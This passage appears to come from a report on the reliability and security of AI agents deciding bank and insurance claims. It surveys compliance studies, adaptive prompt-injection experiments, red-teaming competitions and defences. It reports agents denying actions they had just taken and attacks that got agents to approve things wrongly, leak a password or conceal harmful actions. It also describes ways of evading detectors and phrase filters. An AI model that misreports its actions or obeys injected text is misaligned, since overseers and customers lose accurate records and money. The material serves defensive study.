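| Harness | All four models | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software runs the lookups, then the model returns one list of actions | 90.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| Model chooses its own tool calls, with the manual in view | 88.8% | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| Same, but the model has to search for the relevant part of the manual | 87.3% | 82.1% | 87.8% |
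| Same as the second, plus a long customer history | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.8% |
| Same as the second, plus a reviewer that can block actions and messages | 92.1% | 93.6% | 89.7% |

The averages differ by less than five points, but the Qwen model's results vary by 11.5 points. It ranked first of the four models with the reviewer and last when it had to search the manual. The DeepSeek model's results barely changed. A statistical test of whether the harness affects models differently fell just short of the usual threshold (p = 0.07), so the pattern is likely but needs a larger study. If it is real, a bank or insurer can't assume that a test result will still hold after the surrounding software changes.

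The reviewer, a second copy of the same model, reduced rule violations from 9.6% to 6.4% of cases without causing more wrongful refusals, but the model had to process about 1.8 times as much text. Agents correctly handled 66.7% of cases involving the rule that lets customers withdraw from a loan within 14 days, with or without the reviewer, probably because it miscounted the days in the same way they did. Insurance claims also depend on dates, such as when a policy starts or a waiting period ends, and ordinary code can calculate these reliably.

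Huyut also compared what agents did with what they told customers. In 26.1% of the 287 violations, two judge models agreed that the agent had denied an action it had just taken. Typically, the agent processed a late withdrawal and then told the customer that the deadline had passed. A manager who read only the correspondence would have recorded these cases as correct refusals. The denials were most common in the harness where the model listed its actions before writing its message. Sometimes it corrected its date calculation in the message, after it had already listed the withdrawal. The scripted customer's second message was written as if the agent had refused, which may have encouraged some of the denials. The tested models were of moderate size and ran with reasoning switched off, so stronger models might count days better.

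Richardson, Meyers and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting*, found a larger effect in insurance. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 635 invented applications for small-business cover, which it had to accept, reject or refer to a person. The model was right 77.6% of the time with a single request per application. A workflow that checked for missing facts, consulted outside data and reviewed its reasoning raised this to 86.5%. Retrieving passages from the underwriting guide without those steps gave 76.9%, so the steps helped more than the added text did.

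The workflow helped most when a decisive fact was missing from every source and the right answer was to refer the case. It handled 84.3% of these applications correctly, against 56.7% for the single request, which wrongly accepted or rejected the other 43%. The overall gain of 8.9 points is about twice the spread in Huyut's averages, but it comes from one model, and the Qwen model's results in the banking test varied by more than that.

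The studies disagree much more about how often agents follow the rules at all. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in banking, insurance and four other regulated fields. The agents reached the right outcome in 69.3% of 840 runs, but they also followed the required process in only 13.8%. That process included steps such as telling a customer where to send written confirmation of a dispute. Both studies tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which passed 13.3% of its runs in *CXBench* and between 84.6% and 92.9% of the cases in the simulated bank, depending on the harness.

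Most of that gap probably comes from what each study counted as a failure. Huyut's program checked for specific forbidden or missing actions. Yu and colleagues failed a run if it missed any item on a checklist, and a judge model assessed many of the items. An expert who reviewed 120 runs agreed with about 95% of the failures the judge found. This suggests that the failures came more from demanding rules than from a harsh judge, although the team had used the same runs to refine the judge. An insurer that quotes a compliance rate for its agent therefore needs to state which duties the rate covers.

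### Real loan applications at Erste Bank

Tests on invented files don't show how well models handle a bank's own paperwork. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype built during an internship at Erste Bank in Austria. The prototype checks company loan applications against the bank's lending policy, and staff make the decision.

The prototype uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in two stages. The model first reads the policy's 90 paragraphs and turns those about the content of an application into structured rules. Each of five runs produced 34 to 36 rules, including the 16 that an expert had marked as critical. A person can then correct the rules. In the second stage, the model compares an application with one rule at a time and gives a verdict with evidence.

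Voboril had a model check 11 real applications against 36 rules, making 396 checks. The model marked 290 as compliant, 41 as policy exceptions and 38 as non-compliant. It lacked the information to decide 25 and referred two to a person. A policy exception is a permitted departure from the rules that staff have to declare. The bank already knew of 13 exceptions in these applications, and the model flagged 11 of them.

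In one of the two misses, the model recognised the exception but marked the rule as met because the application had already declared the exception. The other miss concerned covenants, which are promises a borrower makes to the lender, such as keeping debt below a set level. The new loan had none, but the file ended with a list of covenants from an earlier loan, and the model could not tell which loan they belonged to. A claim file that includes papers from a previous loss could cause the same confusion.

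The model also found problems that the bank's reviewers had missed, including undeclared exceptions for missing collateral. But it raised false alarms too, and Voboril did not count them all because an expert would have had to examine every finding. The share of warnings worth acting on is therefore unknown. The sample was also small, and detecting 11 out of 13 is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 58% to 96%. Still, the study shows that a current model can usefully check real files when it handles one rule at a time and a person reads the results.

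### Telling an attack from an ordinary mistake

A high rate of ordinary error makes attacks harder to measure. Let p₁ be the share of invalid claims that an agent approves without an attack and p₂ the share with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly this many claims in each group:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

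If a planted document raises wrongful approvals from 20% to 25%, a tester needs about 1,100 claims to detect the change. If it raises them from 2% to 7%, about 270 are enough. A tester can usually use fewer claims by running the same files with and without the document and counting the decisions that change. The tester then also needs to run the clean files repeatedly, because a model may change its answer for no visible reason.

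Many mistakes do recur, though. Toles and colleagues made two sets of documents for each combination of question and correct answer. When Gemini 3.1 Pro got the first set wrong, it was 10.7 times as likely to get the second wrong as when it got the first right. Asking the model again, or taking a majority vote over several runs, would do little to correct such mistakes. For example, when the seven models were asked which deposits might come from abroad and had only the senders' names to go on, they picked out 74.0% of deposits from people or companies with non-English names and 15.7% of those from senders with English names.

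A dishonest claimant could exploit a recurring mistake without injecting anything. If people learned that an insurer's agent usually attributes rot to the most recent burst pipe, a household could submit an accurate invoice and still collect the extra $3,600.

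## Experiments that attack deciding agents

In an adaptive attack, the attacker writes a document, sees how the agent responds and then rewrites it, instead of just hoping that a claim triggers one of the agent's usual mistakes. Jain and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to such an attack on a claims decision.

In each of the 21 scenarios, a model does a job such as reviewing expenses, and the attacker controls one part of what it reads. A second model plays the attacker. It writes its text, reads the defending model's full reply and feedback from a scoring program, and tries again, up to 15 times. The defender starts each round with no memory of earlier ones, much as an insurer's agent might when a new claim arrives. The scoring program checks each reply for one output, such as approval of a particular expense, and ends the rounds at the first success.

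Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender. Each of the 9 pairings fought five battles in each of 21 scenarios, for a total of 945. The attackers won 3 battles in the first round, all against Gemini. Over 15 rounds, they won 7.9% of battles against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. The gap between Opus and GPT-5.4 is small enough to be chance.

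The choice of attacker made an even bigger difference. Out of 315 battles each as the attacker, Opus won 53, Gemini 38 and GPT-5.4 17. Jain and colleagues point out that a model's refusals can limit the attacks it finds, so refusals may explain some of GPT-5.4's failures. Human fraudsters would not have that problem. The three attackers together also found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, though they had three times as many battles. An insurer that tests its agent with a single attacking model will therefore probably miss some weaknesses.

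### Four decisions to approve something

Four of the scenarios involve approving or rating something the attacker wants to get through. Each defender fought 15 battles in each of these four.

| Decision | What the attacker writes | What counts as success | Opus 4.6 lost | GPT-5.4 lost | Gemini 2.5 Pro lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expense claim | The reason for the expense | Automatic approval | 0 | 1 | 1 |
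| Vendor assessment | One answer in a questionnaire | A security score of 70 or more | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Scientific paper | The authors' reply to reviewers | Acceptance of a paper that scored too low | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Program code | An argument for approving unsafe code | A verdict of "approved" | 3 | 7 | 7 |

The results for code probably overstate the danger. The scoring program checked the verdict but not which version of the code the model had approved, so an attacker could win by supplying a repaired version that deserved approval. In 11 of the 17 successful attacks in the code scenario, the reply mentioned repairs. In the other three scenarios, attackers won 17 of 135 battles, and 16 of those 17 wins were against Gemini.

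Of the four, the expense claim is the most like an insurance claim, and the attackers won only 2 of 45 battles over it. In a separate run on a weaker model, OpenAI's small open-weight gpt-oss-20b, the attacker won 37 of 50 battles over the expense claim and 24 of 50 over the vendor. That matters to a bank or insurer that prefers to run a small model itself.

Fifteen battles per defender is a small sample, so Jain and colleagues repeated the paper scenario with 60. Opus lost none, GPT-5.4 lost one and Gemini lost 26. In July 2026 they ran it again with Opus as the only attacker. Gemini lost 47 of 60, while Opus again lost none and GPT-5.4 lost one. The repeats confirm that Gemini 2.5 Pro was vulnerable to forged authority, a weakness that one extra paragraph of instructions removed in a further trial. They don't give a typical rate for approval decisions, because Jain and colleagues chose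 this scenario after the gap between defenders looked large in the first run.

Opus did worse than Gemini in another repeated scenario, where a coding assistant's context included an earlier user's password. Opus revealed the password in 30 of 60 battles, and Gemini revealed it in 3. An insurer that chose its model by the paper results alone could get an agent that rejects forged findings but leaks another customer's details.

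### What each side remembers

The attackers improved because they could see their earlier attempts and the replies. Jain and colleagues ran 36 battles with this memory and 36 without it, allowing 15 attempts per battle in both groups. Attackers with memory won 13 battles, and those without it won none. Repeated attempts therefore did little without memory, although the sample is small and the true success rate without it could still be as high as about 10%. Opus was the attacker in 11 of the 13 wins.

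When the defender could see the earlier rounds, the attacker's wins fell from 31 of 54 to 17 of 54. Nearly all of that improvement came from one scenario, in which the attacker tries to get an account number into a list of tasks drawn from a meeting. The attacker's wins in that scenario fell from 13 of 18 to 1 of 18. In the paper acceptance scenario, the attacker won 5 of 18 whether or not the defender could see the earlier rounds.

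An insurer can give the agent this kind of memory by keeping every version of a claim in one file and showing the agent the whole file. Based on these small numbers, the memory may help more against someone who keeps pushing for the same odd action than against someone who forges a finding that the agent believes.

Attackers can also reuse successful inputs. Jain and colleagues replayed the exact input sequences from 62 successful battles three times against every model. The inputs worked again in 67% of trials on the model they had first worked on and in 12% on the other two. A household that found a successful wording could pass it on to others, who would not need to experiment. Switching to another model would often stop the attack, although inputs that had worked on GPT-5.4 also worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials.

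### From the experiment to a claim

The household with the rotten floor would have a harder time than these attackers, who knew which output counted as success, saw the whole reply and could try again at once. A claimant might wait weeks and then see only a payment or a refusal. But insurers owe policyholders an explanation, and a household told that the invoice attributes the rot to a slow leak knows exactly which statement blocked its claim. Insurers also can't treat every resubmission as an attack, since honest claimants often send more evidence after a refusal.

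The defending models also had no tools, and nothing acted on their decisions. This limitation matters less for injected approvals, because in straight-through processing the insurer's software acts on the model's written decision. Tools could still make attacks either more or less likely to succeed. An agent that can search the insurer's records might discover that no adjuster ever inspected the damage, but each extra document it opens is another place where an attacker could plant instructions.

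Jain and colleagues revised the scenarios partly so that attacks could succeed after several rounds, so the 7.9–16.8% range describes 21 chosen tasks and can't serve as an estimate for insurance. The correct decisions also seem to have been fairly obvious, because almost no attack worked on the first attempt. In *InsClaimBench*, models made the wrong decision on about one claim in five without any attack. A false document may more easily change the decision on a claim that is already difficult for the model. None of these studies tested false documents on difficult claims, which is the combination an insurer would most need to know about.

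### Attacks by people

Human attackers bring ideas that models may miss or refuse to try. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. The security company Gray Swan ran it with several AI developers and the British and US government institutes that test AI. The 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000 and made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models.

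The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. A participant wrote text for one place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as an email. To succeed, the text usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and keep any sign of that action out of its final message. This concealment matters for an insurer whose managers read the agent's summary but not its log of tool calls.

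In total, 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attempts against agents that called tools, the kind most like a claims agent, succeeded 4.8% of the time, compared with 2.5% for coding agents. Participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

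The harmful actions stayed close to what the agent was already doing. In one scenario, an agent checking a user's email for urgent messages marks a notice about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. This is more like an injected approval than an order to do something unrelated would be. But the harmful actions were always clearly against the user's wishes, whereas paying a claim is wrong only if the facts don't support it.

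Participants often tried several versions of an attack before submitting one for judging, and the success rates count all these tries. Of the 67,634 submitted attempts, 12.8% succeeded, though people submitted the ones that looked promising. Participants also saw the conversation leading up to the attack and knew which tool call they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for a single attempt. This seems right given what the attackers knew, but less certain given how the models were set up. Most of the models ran with reasoning switched off, and the organisers asked vendors to turn off filters that would normally screen the text, so a working agent might also resist more attacks than the tested models did.

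The average participant made about 585 attempts, more than any household could make with its own claim. The practical danger is that a claimant uses an attack someone else has developed. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. An insurer therefore gains little by keeping its model's name secret, because an attack developed on a strong model often works on weaker ones.

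Gray Swan keeps repeating the competition because attacks and models change quickly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, with scenarios including unintended financial transactions.

### Older tests and the problem of known attacks

Earlier tests mostly measured whether planted text could divert an agent from its task. *InjecAgent* (2024) sorted such attacks by the kind of harm they caused. *AgentDojo* (2024), built at ETH Zurich, added simulated workplaces, including one where an agent does a customer's banking. An attack there succeeds if the agent completes a malicious task that the customer never requested, so even the banking cases differ from a wrongful approval. In 2025 a public competition collected 1.8 million attacks on 22 models. Its organisers found, as Dziemian and colleagues did later, that a model's family and training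 predicted its resistance better than its general ability did. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these tests, so the individual scores are mainly of historical interest.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports a result that is still relevant to any insurer reading a vendor's security figures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested an agent that used the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the *AgentDojo* workplaces. The strongest known attack succeeded only 11% of the time. CAISI staff and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and tried them on office tasks they had set aside. The success rate rose to 81%.

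The new attacks also worked in the banking, travel and chat workplaces, although they weren't designed for them. A low score on a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will handle new ones. CAISI also measured success rates for five malicious tasks, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average was 57%, but the rates for individual tasks were far above and below it. For a claims agent, an average over letters, status changes and payments could similarly hide a high rate for payments.

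### One attempt and many attempts

When CAISI tried each of those five attacks 25 times, the average share that succeeded at least once rose from 57% to 80%. A standard formula describes the effect of repetition. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then each fails with probability 1 − p and all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one success is:

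P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a planted document has a 1% chance of making the agent pay for the rot, a household that submits it three times has about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99³). A dishonest repairer who puts the same text in 200 customers' invoices has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

The insurer can expect 200 × 0.01 = 2 wrongful payments from the repairer, which cost $7,200 if each is worth $3,600. This average stays the same whether or not the attempts are independent, but the 87% chance of at least one wrongful payment assumes that they are. If the agent instead treated 200 nearly identical invoices in exactly the same way, they would all fail or all succeed. The chance of any loss would then be only 1%, but the loss would be $720,000. Real cases probably lie between these two, since Jain and colleagues found that successful inputs worked again about two-thirds of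 the time on the same model. An insurer that sees one such payment should therefore look for more from the same repairer.

An adaptive attack breaks the independence assumption in a different way, because the attacker uses each failure to improve the next attempt. The formula remains correct if p can change:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Here p₂ is the probability that the second attempt succeeds after the first has failed, and so on. In the battles run by Jain and colleagues, p₁ was 3 ÷ 945, or about 0.32%. The next table compares their results with those expected if the probability had stayed at p₁ for every attempt.

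| Rounds allowed | Battles the attacker had won | Observed rate | Rate if p had stayed at 0.32% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 945 | 0.32% | 0.32% |
| 3 | 35 of 945 | 3.70% | 0.95% |
| 5 | 48 of 945 | 5.08% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 85 of 945 | 8.99% | 3.13% |
| 15 | 108 of 945 | 11.43% | 4.66% |

Over 15 rounds, the attackers won about two and a half times as many battles as independent attempts would have. In rounds 2 and 3 they won about 1.7% of the remaining battles per round, roughly five times the rate in round 1. The rate then fell to between 0.5% and 0.8%. Plausibly, attackers learn the most from the first reply, and the battles still undecided by round 4 are mostly the hard ones. If so, a claims agent's first refusal letter would be the most useful one to an attacker. The total number of wins was still rising at round 15, when Jain and colleagues stopped to save computing costs.

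The simple formula can also predict too many successes when some targets are hard. With p = 57%, at least one of 25 independent attempts would succeed almost every time. CAISI observed 80%, because some tasks almost never worked however often the testers tried. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives similar figures from a Gray Swan benchmark. Strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, while the formula predicts 38% for ten and 99% for 100.

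The two errors skew the estimate in opposite directions, and a tester can't tell in advance which will be larger. An insurer therefore can't calculate its risk over 15 attempts from a vendor's figure for one attempt. It has to measure repeated attempts directly, with an attacker that reads the agent's replies.

### The newest models

Successors to the models in these experiments resist known attacks much better. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Gray Swan tested OpenAI's September 2026 model with 1,810 attacks from the Arena's rounds in early 2026. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which decided about 80% of the claims in *InsClaimBench* correctly.

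That is a large improvement in one generation, but people wrote the 1,810 attacks against earlier models, and nobody revised them in response to GPT-6 Astra's replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 11% on the same kind of test before CAISI wrote new attacks for it. GPT-6 Astra may well hold up better against new attacks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but the 8.5% doesn't establish that.

In OpenAI's internal tests of indirect injection, the model resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. The attacker was GPT-Red, an automated system that OpenAI also uses to train its models to resist injection, so the result may overstate how well the model resists attacks it hasn't trained against. GPT-Red is still a strong attacker. When OpenAI compared it with human attackers on a copy of the Arena, with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared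 with 13% for the humans. Criminals with a comparable tool would need far less patience to find a working attack than the Arena's participants did.

Anthropic's models have improved too. Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external benchmark for indirect injection. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its replacement on November 9. New models arrive every few months, so an insurer can seldom rely on published attack results for the exact model it uses.

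The Gray Swan attacks in OpenAI's system card also aim at different harms, such as stealing data, destroying it or making an unauthorised transaction. An agent that wrongly pays a claim does none of these, because it is authorised to pay claims. The 8.5% is therefore weak evidence about injected approvals, and probably even weaker evidence about false records such as the household's addendum.

OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra for ordinary mistakes in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking records and complicated permissions. The model made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 4.3%, even with its default policy on when to ask the user for approval. Its predecessor's rate was 7.4%.

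### The order of the documents

Details unrelated to an attack can also change its result. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, ran the same 400 attack cases repeatedly on seven agents built on open-weight models, changing only a technical setting that affects the order in which the agent sees its tools. For one agent, this reversed the outcome in up to 17% of cases. The overall success rate moved by no more than five percentage points, because some attacks began to work while others stopped. This is another reason to run each claim file several times, both with and without a planted document.

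Bounite and Iklassov then tested seven models as judges that allow a proposed tool call, block it or refer it to the user. They gave each judge the same evidence in different orders. Six of the models changed their decisions on between 17% and 91% of the 98 proposed actions. The seventh, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, changed its decision on 7%.

Bounite and Iklassov assume an attacker may control the order of the evidence, because whoever assembles a request to the judge can choose it. In insurance, the claimant often decides which document to upload first. If a claims agent were as sensitive to order as most of these judges, the household might get the full $4,800 by placing a letter about the burst pipe ahead of the invoice that mentions the slow leak. Every page could be genuine, so a filter for planted text would find nothing. The experiment used proposed tool calls instead of claim files,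 so the effect on claims could be smaller. An insurer could measure it by shuffling the documents in old claims and counting how often its agent changes the payment.

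## Experiments on technical defences

An insurer can protect an easily swayed agent by rewriting its prompt, choosing a model trained to resist attacks, screening incoming documents or limiting what the agent's software will carry out. On the water-damage claim, four things could cause a wrong payment: a hidden instruction in the invoice to approve the claim, a false record such as the household's addendum about an inspection, forged evidence such as the repairer's lie about the rot, and a corrupted claim number, payee or amount. No single defence stops all four. Telling the model to be careful is the weakest approach, while the strongest defences run in ordinary code, which works the same way whatever the documents contain.

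### Warnings, delimiters and phrase filters

Guidewire's guidance for claims agents starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the insurer gives the model. The sample prompt describes everything in a claim document as untrusted third-party data. It tells the model not to obey any instruction found there, including one to approve or deny the claim, and to flag such text as a possible attack.

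The insurer's software then puts each document between delimiters, tags that mark where it begins and ends. It deletes any copies of those tags inside the document, because an attacker could otherwise write a closing tag and make the text after it look like the insurer's own. The opening tag names the type of source, such as a demand letter, an adjuster's note or an upload. If the software assigns that label itself, it labels the household's addendum an upload, which gives the model a clue that no adjuster wrote it.

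Guidewire adds a filter that searches for five word patterns, which cover commands to ignore earlier instructions, take on a new role or new instructions, or reveal the prompt. A polite request to approve the full $4,800 matches none of them, and neither does the addendum. The filter first simplifies the text to catch disguised spellings, but the printed sample misses words with hyphens between their letters, a disguise it mentions. It turns the hyphens into spaces, and the resulting row of single letters matches no pattern. When the sample does find a match, it logs a warning and still passes the passage to the model.

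*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) tested delimiters on two very small models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. The attacks were meant to make the model print a marker, reveal another customer's secret or name a forbidden tool. They succeeded in 18 of 48 runs without a defence and in 21 of 48 with delimiters. That difference could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that delimiters help overall. Delimiters seemed to reduce the success of attacks involving the forbidden tool, from 15 to 11 out of 16, and to increase the success of attacks seeking the secret, from 3 to 9 out of 16.

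Alpay and Alpay explain the result by asking whether the harmful text still reaches the model. They write the overall risk, R, as:

R = q × p_open + (1 − q) × p_closed

Here q is the share of attacks whose harmful text the model can still see, p_open is the chance that such an attack succeeds, and p_closed is the chance of a violation when the defence has removed the text. Delimiters leave q at 1, so the outcome depends on how the model reacts to the text. Deleting the names of forbidden tools from the text reduced q to 0 for one type of attack, and successes fell from 15 of 16 to none. Combining deletion, filtering and delimiters stopped all 48 attacks, while a rough measure of usefulness on harmless tasks fell only from 0.361 to 0.335.

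An insurer can't get the same result for wrongful approvals. The agent has to read the invoice, and approving a claim is one of its permitted actions, so there is no forbidden action name to delete. Alpay and Alpay also used fixed attacks, which makes their result of zero less convincing.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested two prompt defences in *AgentDojo*'s simulated workplaces. One marks off trusted text, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that kept revising its text succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. The revised text often presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete before it could finish the user's task.

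Warnings and delimiters cost an insurer almost nothing and may still stop a crude instruction to approve a claim. But they do not reliably block any of the four routes, and they do nothing against the repairer's lie, because the model would be reading the invoice as it should.

### A rule about later additions

A warning can work better if it describes a particular trick. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to the defending model's instructions, telling it to distrust a later addendum or certification that contradicts the original findings and to rely on the earlier or main part of the material. They ran 540 battles, half with the paragraph and half without. Claude Opus 4.6 was always the attacker, faced the same three defenders as before, and could revise its text up to 15 times.

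The attacker's wins fell from 110 of 270 to 70 of 270, but the effect depended heavily on the task.

| What the attacker wanted | Wins without the paragraph | Wins with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of a weak scientific paper | 13 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| A free item from a game merchant | 10 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| A passing security score for a vendor | 6 of 45 | 1 of 45 |
| A banned account number in a task list | 30 of 45 | 23 of 45 |
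| Approval of unsafe code | 33 of 45 | 28 of 45 |
| A previous user's password | 18 of 45 | 18 of 45 |

All 23 wins that disappeared from the first two rows had come against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other two models had lost no battles on those tasks, so the paragraph mainly corrected one model's tendency to accept forged authority. The smaller changes in the vendor, account-number and code rows could be due to chance. Even zero losses in 45 battles is consistent with a true loss rate of up to about 8%.

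In the water-damage claim, the paragraph works well against the household's addendum. The addendum contradicts the invoice, which attributes the rot to a slow leak. Under the rule, the agent favours the invoice and pays $1,200. But honest claim files also change over time. A real adjuster's report usually arrives after the repairer's invoice, and a repairer may need to correct a mistake. Under the rule, the agent would distrust both the report and the correction. It would also favour a false record that the household sent on the first day.

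Ranking statements by author would be safer than ranking them by date. For example, the insurer could count a statement as an adjuster's finding only if it comes from the insurer's own inspection system. Jain and colleagues checked whether the paragraph made the models less helpful on ordinary requests. They judged 22 of 30 replies helpful without it and 23 of 30 with it. The test covered only ten topics, too few to show whether the models had begun to reject honest corrections.

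### Trained resistance and detectors

Developers can also train a model on examples of attacks so that it learns to ignore them, or add a detector, usually a small separate model, that classifies incoming text as safe or unsafe before the main model reads it. Two studies from 2025 found that both methods failed against attackers who adapted to them.

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences on two small models and got past each of them more than half the time. Extra training cut the attacks' success rate on one model from 56% to 12%, but the rate rose again when the researchers designed attacks to defeat that training. They had full access to the models' internal workings, which a claimant would not have with a commercial model.

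Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, some of them designed to stop attacks from users rather than from documents. Attacks on Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, succeeded 2% of the time in its developers' tests and 96% in those by Nasr and colleagues. Three detectors let through more than 90% of the revised attacks, and a fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. The search program that revised the attacks had access to the detector's confidence score, which helped it. Many of the successful texts read like routine company policy, and a detector strict enough to catch them would have flagged far more harmless text. That is a serious problem in insurance, where honest files are full of policies, approvals and requests for payment.

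*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker that is closer to a real claimant. The attacker never sees the defence, learns only how often its text succeeds, and gets six rounds of revision. The detector PIGuard had stopped every fixed attack on an agent built on OpenAI's older GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the revised attacks succeeded. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate rose only from 0% to 4.6%. PIGuard and a similar detector, ProtectAI, also reduced the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed by a quarter to a half, because they removed text it needed.

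Ma and colleagues then sorted the tasks by how much the user had left to the documents:

- The user states the action and every detail, such as a new address to record.
- The user states the action but leaves a detail to a document, such as the amount and payee on a bill.
- The user leaves the choice of action to a document, such as a to-do list.

With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, revised attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user had fully specified the action and 54.2% when the document determined it. If an agent is told to "decide this claim", the documents affect both whether the insurer pays and how much. The policy's rules narrow those choices more than a to-do list does, so a claims agent is probably somewhere between these two cases. An insurer could reduce the risk by giving the agent narrower jobs, such as listing the items on an invoice.

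Newer models resist prompt injection much better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026), a Google DeepMind report, tested Gemini 4 Argon, one of the strongest public models. For each of 100 scenarios, 16 copies of an attacking model worked in teams, shared notes and made up to 320 attempts between them. The table shows the number of scenarios in which each target resisted every attempt when Argon was the attacker.

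| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted for 150 attempts | Scenarios resisted for all 320 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1 | 1 |

The last three are open-weight models, so their near-total failure matters to any insurer that wants to keep medical files on its own computers. Argon did much better, but its result depends on the attacker. Three weaker Gemini models broke none of Argon's scenarios within 150 attempts, while Argon broke 13 when attacking itself. The protection an insurer measures today could therefore shrink when criminals get stronger models.

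Google had switched off the defences that normally surround its models, so a finished product might do better. But attacks on a claims agent may be easier than the ones tested, which aimed at harmless tool calls unrelated to the user's task. One of Argon's strengths as an attacker was making the unwanted call look like something the task needed. An attacker who wants a claim approved can skip that work, because approving a claim looks equally harmless and is already part of the task.

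These percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the studies used different tasks, models and attackers. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, also warn against comparing results from defences that act at different points in a system. A resistant model makes an order to approve much less likely to work, though such an order can still succeed. The model helps less against a false record and does nothing against the repairer's lie.

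*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compares defences inside the model with one outside it. An automated attacker tried to extract secrets from nine set-ups in more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. The outside defence, a program that checked replies before they left the system, allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Checking for leaks is easier than checking insurance decisions, because a program can search a reply for a known secret but can't search for a wrongful approval in the same way.

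### Separating the plan from the documents

Ordinary code can still restrict which actions the agent takes. Guidewire recommends least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its job requires. Developers write down who may use each tool and what data it reads or changes, and the software checks permission again before every call. Most agents that summarise claims shouldn't have any tool that writes or deletes. If the model that reads the repairer's invoice has no payment tool, an instruction in the invoice can't directly cause a payment, but it can still distort the summary that a payment program or a manager relies on.

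CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, takes this separation further. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the system uses two models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that carries out a program step by step. On the water-damage claim, it would work roughly like this:

1. A planning model sees the insurer's instruction but none of the claim documents. It writes a short program: look up the policy, read the invoice, find the cause of each item, calculate the amount and pay.
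2. The interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from the invoice, a reading model that has no tools extracts it.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a written policy checks those labels and allows or refuses the call.

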